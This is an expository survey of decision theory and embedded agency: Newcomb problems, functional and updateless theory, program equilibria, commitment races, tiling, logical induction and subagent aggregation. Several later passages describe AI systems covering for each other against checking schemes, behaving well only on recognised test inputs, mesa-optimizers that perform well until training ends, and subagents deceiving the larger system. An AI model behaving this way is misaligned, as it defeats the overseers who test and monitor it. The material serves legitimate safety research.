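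Causal theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that the reward doesn't make them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards an action, regardless of how the agent arrives at it, and that any agent is free to take one box. Aryal and colleagues hold that causal and evidential agents both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), causal theory outperforms evidential theory if the agent's model is correct and its choice of theory has no direct effect on its payoff. Newcomb's problem seems to violate the second condition, because the predictor can foresee what a follower of each theory will do and fill the box accordingly.

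### Choosing a policy in advance

Causal and evidential agents both do badly in a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit devised. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a ride to the city if it will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce this, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent means to pay. Death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal agent gains nothing by paying, and an evidential agent would be sorry to learn that it had lost $1,000. Neither would pay, so the driver usually leaves them behind. Their expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. The functional agent pays, because the driver's decision depends on what the agent's decision procedure outputs for the situation "I have reached the city".

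Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes this a general principle. An agent should do whatever it would have committed to before learning which situation it would be in. The standard test is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described the same year. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. In advance, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Causal and evidential agents refuse once the coin has landed tails, because paying then only loses them $100. An updateless agent still pays, because paying was the better policy in advance.

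Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent game that doesn't need an uncannily accurate predictor. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she gets a high card. This policy loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% every time and she loses only 25 cents, so an updateless Alice keeps even a low card hidden.

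| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Abstains | Smokes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |

The functional agent pays in the last case because it is updateless too. It keeps its original probabilities and uses an observation only to identify which output of its procedure it is choosing. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, it chooses a whole policy at once.

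The updateless principle works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. An embedded agent will think of possibilities that its earlier self missed and so made no plan for. The agent also has to decide how much mathematics its earlier self knew. If the predictor used an uncomputed digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent would have to choose a policy as if it hadn't worked out the digit. Nobody has satisfactorily combined updateless theory with logical uncertainty.

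### Where one agent ends

In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the theories differ on what counts as the agent. The payoffs are again 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. The causal agent identifies itself with one machine and treats the other machine's move as part of the environment, so both copies defect. The functional agent identifies itself with a computation, wherever it runs, so it chooses for both machines at once and they cooperate. An updateless agent also counts the same computation in situations that never arose as part of itself.

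The evidential agent also cooperates, but without treating the copy as part of itself. It takes into account anything that its action is evidence about, whether that is a copy or a lesion. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) distinguishes the theories by how much of the world an agent imagines changing along with its action: a great deal in evidential theory, as little as possible in causal theory, and something in between in functional theory.

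So the unified agent's first assumption, a fixed boundary, is partly a choice of decision theory. That choice becomes much harder when the other player is only similar to the agent. If the players make the same move with probability q, an evidential agent values cooperating at 2q and defecting at q + 3(1 − q), so it cooperates when q is above 75%. A functional agent instead needs to know how the other program's output would change if its own did. Demski and Garrabrant expect this control to fall off sharply as programs become less alike, but they have no method for calculating it.

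### Programs that read each other's code

If two programs can read each other's code before they move, they can cooperate without settling what either controls. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then plays the prisoner's dilemma. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player gains by switching, because CliqueBot defects against any other program. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program's code makes both defect.

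A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, the simulations never end. (Reflective oracles avoid this regress, but no real program can consult one.) *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces simulation with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

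Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would contain proofs of both parts, so □(A and B) → (A and B). Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "A and B", so both programs cooperate. The FairBots can be written in different programming languages, because the argument depends only on what they do.

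Here, as in the five-and-ten problem, finding a proof triggers the action that makes its conclusion true. FairBot does well because its proof triggers the action we want. However, it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 where it could safely have got 3. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits the unconditional cooperator.

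These agents search through infinitely many proofs, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives similar results for programs that could actually run. DupocBot, for example, defects unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates, and for large enough k it cooperates with a copy of itself. CupodBot swaps the two actions, cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The outcome of a game between the two was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it for their own proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

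Their system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable symbols, so swapping the two throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so the two must play opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects, and CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. The symmetry also means that two CupodBots with a large k defect against each other, although CupodBot sounds like the more trusting program. When k is large, two copies of either program take whichever action requires a proof. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

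*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept because it requires programs that are fully transparent to each other. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which each program receives only a probability distribution over possible opponents. They prove that if both players can change their programs' behavior without the other noticing, the pure equilibria produce only the ordinary game's outcomes, in this case mutual defection. In their experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

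Some safety schemes use AI systems to check each other, and these schemes fail if the systems cooperate by covering for each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about one another. The same theorem is also relevant to testing. If people observe a system's behavior only on test inputs, and the system can recognize those inputs, it can behave differently on all other inputs without being caught.

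### The missing account of logical counterfactuals

FairBot reasons only about what is provable, but a functional agent has to imagine its procedure giving a different output from the one it gives. Because the procedure is a mathematical function, this is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of their theory. Their formula requires a graph that already shows what depends on the procedure's output. With the right graph, a functional agent easily solves the five-and-ten problem, because setting its output to 10 makes the world's output 10. But the proof-searching agent failed because it had no such graph and had to work out for itself what depended on its action.

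The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a journal, which rejected it. His *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that we have no good models for supposing something impossible. In mathematics, a false assumption implies everything. By that rule, if functional theory recommended two boxes when in fact it recommends one, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still obey the laws of probability under such a supposition.

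Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They argue that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast depends on its choice. Their defenders add that a causal agent also has to get its graph from somewhere. This reply is weaker, because Pearl showed how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". This is an ordinary possibility, so the agent would avoid supposing something impossible, but it would still need a rule for what else to change.

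The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) raises a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same algorithm if it means the opposite on the foreign one. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm, and therefore no fact about what a functional agent should do. One reply is that notation doesn't matter as long as working out one calculator's answer tells you the other's. That seems right for calculators and exact copies, but it leaves open how much a loosely similar program depends on the agent.

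Most real predictors would not run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. A functional agent would presumably treat this as mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggests to MacAskill that the theory's supporters could accept that result. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its motivation, because the intuition for taking one box never depended on how the predictor worked.

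### Disputed verdicts

Other objections are that the theory gives definite but wrong answers. In MacAskill's main example, an agent must take one of two boxes. Left may contain a bomb, which would burn the agent to death, and taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right. She left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right and that the bomb is in Left. The functional agent takes Left and dies. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the best option when the agent knows the result of every option.

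From the earlier self's point of view, the functional agent's policy of taking Left even on seeing the note is the better one, unless the agent values its life at more than about $10²⁶. About one in a trillion trillion agents with this policy meets a bomb, and the rest save $100, which nearly all the agents who would take Right have to pay. The same reasoning supports paying Parfit's driver, which many people find sensible. MacAskill objects to the act of someone who already knows that the bomb is there, and no calculation about policies answers that objection.

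Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow functional decision theory get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents we compare. Among agents who already face a blackmailer and could escape ruin by paying $1, those who pay do better. Functional agents do better only if we also count those who are never blackmailed because they are known to refuse. Even then, an environment could punish agents for following functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call such cases unfair and set them aside, because they think an agent's reward should depend on what it does or would do, not on how it decides.

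Another of Schwarz's examples is harder to dismiss as unfair. An agent knows that having children would make it miserable, but it would still rather exist than not. Its father probably faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If the theory advised against having children, the agent would probably not exist, so the functional agent has children and is miserable. A causal agent in the same position would have no children and be happier. Defenders can again count the agents who would never have been born, but here the agent makes its own life worse for the sake of a decision its father has already made.

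For an engineer, the important question may be which dispositions to build into a machine. Schwarz accepts this as a separate question, but instead of changing the decision theory, would build a causal agent that cares about others or is proud enough to refuse blackmail. This handles many ordinary cases, though not Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks practically never arises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal theory fails by its own standard, because a causal agent that could rewrite itself would stop following the theory for future predictions, while still following it for predictions already made. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a later defence of functional theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, gives new counterexamples to the older theories, including one where the optimal action is causally dominated.

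### Commitment races

Updateless agents gain by acting as if they had made commitments in advance, but their rivals can do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes the danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. An agent that cares only about consequences gives way to a commitment it has learned about, so each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so an agent is tempted to do it early, when it has thought least about what it is committing to.

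In a game of chicken, if both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than a standard formula for a fair bargain allows, and the other uses a different formula. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into a war. Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may fail to foresee this and avoid it, because they face pressure to commit before they are wise enough to choose well, and because software can bind itself far more firmly than a person can. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is large.

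In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligent system could escape this pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. This left the more modest claim that the method could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster. A compulsory delay before commitments become binding would also give each side a chance to withdraw, but the agents might race to exploit the delay.

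Programs that can read each other's code can also renegotiate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs programs that look for a result both prefer when their original demands would lead to one that is bad for both. This reduces the harm from incompatible commitments without requiring the two sides to agree on what is fair, but each side has to build in the willingness to renegotiate before the conflict starts.

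## Trusting one's own future reasoning

A unified agent keeps the same goals over time, but an agent that can rewrite itself will keep them only if it chooses to. Suppose the delivery robot is about to install a new version of its control program. The new version will meet roads the old one never saw and draw conclusions the old one can't foresee, so the robot has to decide whether to trust that reasoning in advance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of the same research programme, calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications.

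A useful result must hold even though the old version can't predict exactly what the new one will do. If the old version could, it would already have done the new one's thinking. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this requirement the Vingean principle. The same problem arises when people decide whether to trust an AI system more capable than they are.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft on agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents. In the simplest case, an agent takes an action only if it finds a proof, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Its successor will follow the same rule and use the same system. The agent would like to approve the successor by reasoning as follows:

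1. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. So T proves the safety of any action the successor takes.
3. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
4. So any action the successor takes will be safe.

Step 3 fails. For an action b, it is the statement □S(b) → S(b), where S(b) means "b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if it can already prove S(b). The agent would therefore have to prove the safety of every action its successor might take, one at a time and in advance.

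If T can prove that an action is unsafe, the agent can prove step 3 for that action only by proving that T will never also prove the action safe. This amounts to proving that T is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't approve its successor, even if T is perfectly reliable and the successor is an exact copy of the agent.

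One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. But each generation can prove less than the last, and the tenth successor uses T and can't approve a successor of its own.

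Another way is to change what the agent has to prove. In May 2025, *Working through a small tiling result* described a program that must say whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants every successor in the chain to accept the chocolate. If the program accepts only successors that it can prove will start a chocolate-accepting chain, Löb's theorem stops it from accepting a copy of itself.

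The remedy is to call a program good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts can be proved good in this same sense. Suppose the program accepts a successor exactly when it finds such a proof. To show that the program is good, one has to show that whenever it finds a proof that a successor is good, such a proof exists. This is trivial, so the program accepts its own copy.

In return, the program gives up the conclusion it was originally meant to reach. It can infer that each successor will come with a proof, but not that the successors will take the chocolate, unless it also trusts its proof system. The method is also brittle, because the program rejects a harmless successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists. Accepting that successor would again require trust in T. The essay credits the basic idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier.

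A third option is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might be able to consider its successor very probably safe. That year, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others devised a logic that can describe its own probabilities almost exactly, but no practical computer could use it.

Some researchers also hope to find a probabilistic version of *Payor's Lemma*, by which a system that proves □(□x → x) → x also proves x. The lemma implies that two programs will both cooperate if each cooperates whenever it can prove the sentence "if mutual cooperation is provable, it will happen". The proof of the lemma doesn't use Löb's theorem, so the lemma may carry over to programs that are uncertain about each other.

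### Beliefs as market prices

A probabilistic agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements, and ordinary probability theory can't supply them because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. The usual Dutch book argument doesn't help, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from anyone who hasn't.

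Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weaken the demand. A reasoner with limited computing power can't avoid every losing bet, but it can avoid giving away unlimited amounts to gamblers who also have limited computing power. They describe the reasoner as a stock market that runs as follows:

- Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, so a price of 30 cents means 30%.
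- A slow theorem prover runs alongside the market and adds a few more proved sentences every day.
- The traders are programs. Each day, a trader specifies how many shares it would buy or sell at any given prices, and its orders must change continuously as the prices change.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount forever while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss counts as possible if it is consistent with what the theorem prover has shown so far.

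The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. A trader runs in polynomial time if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose that on day n, for large n, the theorem prover is still nowhere near computing the nth digit of pi, and the market keeps pricing the sentence "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 5 cents. A trader could buy a share each time, and since about one share in ten eventually pays $1, it would gain 5 cents per share on average. If it waits for old shares to pay out before buying many more, its risk stays bounded while its profit keeps growing. If the market kept the price at 20 cents instead, a trader could profit by selling. The price on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows, provided no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance. Once the theorem prover has computed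 a digit, the price of that sentence goes to $1 or $0.

The pricing algorithm looks for a price at which the traders' orders cancel. Suppose one trader values a share at 10 cents and another values it at 30 cents. Each buys in proportion to how far the price is below its valuation, or sells in proportion to how far the price is above it. For the same gap, the first trades three times as many shares as the second. At 15 cents, the first sells exactly as many shares as the second buys, so the algorithm sets the price there. The second trader then loses money over time, because only a tenth of its shares pay out. As that trader approaches its loss limit, the algorithm reduces its orders, and the price moves towards 10 cents. New traders join every day, so every efficient strategy eventually enters the market.

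The continuity requirement guarantees that a suitable price exists, even for paradoxical sentences such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise the share is worthless. A logical inductor's price for such sentences converges to 50 cents, and it stays so close that no trader with continuous orders can profit from knowing which side of 50 cents it is on.

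### What a logical inductor comes to believe

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind, and prove that their algorithm has the first 12. In the limit, its probabilities are consistent with logic and with each other. The algorithm also learns patterns long before the theorem prover can confirm them. For example, if a program always gives outputs in a certain range, the algorithm learns to assign high probability to outputs in that range, even for runs that nobody has time to carry out. Given unlimited time, it predicts sequences at least as well as the universal prior that AIXI uses, apart from a limited amount of error, even though that prior is not computable.

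No algorithm could have all 17 properties. For instance, a computable method whose beliefs are consistent in the limit can't also become certain of every true generalization about numbers as it checks more cases.

The most important result for an agent that has to trust its own future reasoning is that the inductor trusts its later prices. On the assumption that its price for a sentence will be above 80 cents a year from now, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 80% today, with an error that disappears over time. The inductor also doesn't expect its price to drift in a predictable direction. If it regularly expected tomorrow's price to be higher than today's, a trader could profit by buying today and selling tomorrow.

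A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the inductor never proves that those beliefs will be correct. It treats them as better evidence than its current beliefs, much as mathematicians expect to understand a hard problem better after a month of work, even though they can't prove that they will.

These guarantees apply only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor or nonexistent. If someone replaced the first million days of prices with nonsense, the market would still count as a logical inductor. This matters especially for self-modification, because an agent must decide whether to rewrite itself on a particular day, and no theorem guarantees that its beliefs will be any good by then. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is far too slow to use, and it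 has no way to prioritize the sentences that matter for a decision.

### Hypotheses that bid for control

An agent that uses a logical inductor's probabilities to work out the expected utility of each action, and then takes the best one, can keep making the same mistake. A bet about the results of an action never pays out if the agent never takes that action, so a false probability can go uncorrected. Suppose the agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and the inductor starts out assigning a very high probability to the $10 bill being worthless. The agent then always takes the $5, and nobody loses money by betting that the $10 bill is worthless. Making the agent choose at random occasionally would help, but Garrabrant doesn't find it satisfactory to require this of a rational agent.

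*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead. Its agent faces a series of decisions, each with a finite number of options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each decision. The agent tries to maximize only the reward from the current decision. The theory doesn't specify what rewards the other options would have given, so it doesn't need counterfactuals.

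A hypothesis in this theory is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. It is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It must test the hypothesis again and again by following its advice, and the total shortfall between promises and rewards in those tests must grow without limit.

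An auction produces such an agent. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent takes the option that bidder recommends, and the bidder receives the reward.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis recommends the guaranteed reward and promises 0.6, so it breaks even whenever it wins. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.8. It wins at first, but it pays 0.8 for an average reward of 0.5 and soon runs out of money. The agent then takes the guaranteed 0.6. If the guaranteed reward were only 0.4, a third hypothesis that recommended the bet and promised 0.49 would win most rounds, because it could outbid hypotheses that recommended the guaranteed reward and still make a small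 profit on average.

Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that a run of bad luck can't permanently exclude it. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, but the combined allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent loses less and less by testing bad hypotheses.

The theory also handles a problem that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own behaviour cannot solve. The first of two options gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program takes the first option, and nothing if it takes the second. An agent that knew it would take the first option would also know that the second was worth 1, and would take the second instead, contradicting what it knew. The bounded agent finds that the second option gives nothing whenever it tries it, and learns to take the first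 almost every time. For the same reason, it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can learn to cooperate even though neither cares about later rounds. However, cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes, because under the theorem they can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself.

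These agents could run on a real computer, but they need somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses they test. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any agent covering every hypothesis that runs within some time limit must itself exceed that limit. As with logical induction, the theory's guarantees hold only in the long run. The agents also don't plan, because they consider only the current reward, while the decision to accept a successor depends mostly on later rewards.

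A logical inductor has one price for each sentence, although its traders disagree about most of these prices. The auction produces one choice per round from hypotheses that recommend different options. In both cases, the parts that have done well gain influence, and a rule combines the parts so that the whole looks unified from outside. Some researchers have therefore proposed markets and auctions as a way to build an agent out of subagents. But the traders and hypotheses here all compete for the same money or reward, and events show which were right. Neither construction provides a way to settle a disagreement about what to want.

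### Tiling with expected utility

*Understanding Trust* revisits tiling, using agents that maximize expected utility instead of searching for proofs. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, so they do what they would have committed to in advance. Wei Dai proposed two versions of the theory, which lead to quite different results.

In the later version, the agent chooses a complete policy all at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. Suppose one policy has a robot rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, and another has it only pretend to, then behave as the rewired robot would have. In a fair world both policies earn the same payoff, so the robot never has a reason to prefer rewiring itself. But this agent has already planned everything it will ever do, so it has no unknown future reasoning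 to trust.

The earlier version chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about the rest of its policy. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then forgets that choice and must choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent knows it is on its second turn and thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it pressed red on the first, it will press red. Such an agent would gain by modifying itself to choose whole policies.

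Demski and colleagues prove that when such problems are absent, the earlier version has no reason to modify itself. The agent doesn't need to know which actions it will take later, but it must know that it will choose them by the same rule, and it must know, or overestimate, how good those choices will be. Demski and colleagues compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem covers only self-modifications that change a single choice. They present all these results as preliminary sketches.

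A realistic version would need an account of logical uncertainty, but logical induction doesn't fit easily into updateless decision theory, because an updateless agent defers to its earliest beliefs and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show what they would want instead. In it, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. On heads, the predictor asks for $10. On tails, it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads.

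If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them as evidence and pay if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. The hope is that an agent could treat the results of its own thinking the same way, learning from them unless it has a good reason not to. Nobody has worked out how, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. An earlier attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, assumed a form of trust in future beliefs. Its author described this assumption as false in general, though perhaps true of logical inductors under a special condition.

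*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to *Understanding Trust*, drops the assumption that the agent knows the value of its future choices and allows a margin of error instead. If the agent misjudges that value by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, no self-modification looks better than the best alternative by more than ε. The follow-up also combines a bounded rational inductive agent with a logical inductor, and argues that the error shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. The argument requires that the average reward from each combination of choices settle at a fixed value, and that the agent either explore or meet a further condition on how its choices in different situations are related.

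This removes the least realistic assumption, but an average that tends to zero still allows an agent to occasionally favour a harmful rewrite, and one may be enough. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences in a finite time.

### Self-improvement without proofs

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Recent work on self-improving systems uses a weaker standard than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, and aims instead for approximate trust over a limited period. It argues that systems still need an accurate internal model of how they process inputs, make mistakes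 and respond to changes in themselves.

Some coding agents already edit their own code, keeping a tree of modified versions and favouring those that score higher on software engineering tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a version's own score doesn't reliably show how much its descendants will improve, so they estimate its potential from the descendants' scores instead. This may be better at finding capable programs, but a high test score doesn't guarantee that a successor will do what its predecessor was meant to do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that when a system improves itself according to a proxy for its objective, its true performance can fall even if its goals never change.

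## When subagents add up to one agent

Markets and auctions can combine parts that disagree about facts, but not parts that want different things. Such parts may work against each other or against the whole agent, a problem Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment.

### Where conflicting parts come from

An agent might have one part that forms beliefs and another that chooses actions and uses those beliefs to judge its own success. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, deceiving the first part may be easier than improving the world. The design is safe only while the two parts are roughly equal in capability. Demski and Garrabrant say it lacks robustness to relative scale, and warn against relying on an agent's ability to outwit its own parts.

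Some conflicting parts arise when a system divides a task. A system that builds houses might create a subagent to build stairs. A subagent that cared only about stairs would build far too many, but giving it the whole goal of building a good house would create a second house-builder. The subagent therefore has to work towards a simpler target, and it may learn that it is easier to convince the larger system that the stairs are finished than to finish them.

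Others come from search. Machine learning searches a vast space of possible programs for one that scores well, and that program may itself pursue a goal. Researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer. A search for a good pizza-maker might find a system whose goal is to knead dough, which scores well as long as kneading leads to pizza. A more intelligent system might detect that it is in training and score well on purpose until training ends.

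Testing can't rule this out. Suppose a program must print 1 forever, and a single 0 is a disaster. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such delay grows with the length of the program, faster than any computable function. So no computable rule for how long to test is safe for programs of every length.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that designers should aim for a unified system that doesn't work against itself. Other researchers expect capable agents to have parts with their own goals, and ask on what terms those parts could act as one agent.

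### Harsanyi's theorem and the cake problem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard answer in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does the group. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and prefers one option whenever some member prefers it and no member objects. The group must then maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

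U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where every weight is above zero.

The proof starts from the indifference condition, which means the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. A 50% chance of each of two options gives every member the average of its utilities for the two options, and it must likewise give the group the average of its own. The same holds for other probabilities, with the averages weighted accordingly. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The committee that signed Wentworth and Lorell's contract was maximizing such a sum, with equal weights.

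Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks the theorem leaves a group too few options. Suppose Alice and Bob are building a machine to divide 10 cakes between them, and each one's utility is the number of cakes they get. No choice of weights makes the machine prefer an even split. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, giving everything to Alice scores 5.1 and an even split scores only 5. If Bob's weight is larger, he gets everything. If the weights are equal, every division scores 5, so the machine is indifferent, and the slightest bribe could make it give all the cakes to one of them.

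Alice and Bob could toss a coin for all the cakes. But an expected utility maximizer never prefers a gamble to both of its possible results, so the machine would have no reason to insist on the toss. The loser would also have a reason to back out. And since Alice and Bob can learn each other's utilities only by asking, each may gain by lying.

One reply to Ngo is that people who really valued cake this way would be happy with the sum. Suppose they have $12 to spend, and one person's favourite cake costs $1 while the other's costs $2. When they build the machine, each is equally likely to be the one with the cheaper favourite. With equal weights, the machine spends all the money on the cheaper cakes, so each person expects 0.5 × 12 = 6 cakes. Splitting the money evenly would buy 6 cakes for one and 3 for the other, an average of 4.5 each. If each extra cake matters less than the last, sharing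 gives a higher sum. For example, if utility is the square root of the number of cakes, splitting 10 cakes evenly gives 2 × √5, or about 4.5, while giving them all to one person gives about 3.2.

Ngo accepts both points but argues that such deals are fragile. Each side gains by misreporting what it would give up, and a side that learns it will get nothing has a reason to break the agreement. This is a serious problem for separate agents that merge, but less so for the parts of one machine if its designers can read the parts' utilities and enforce the terms.

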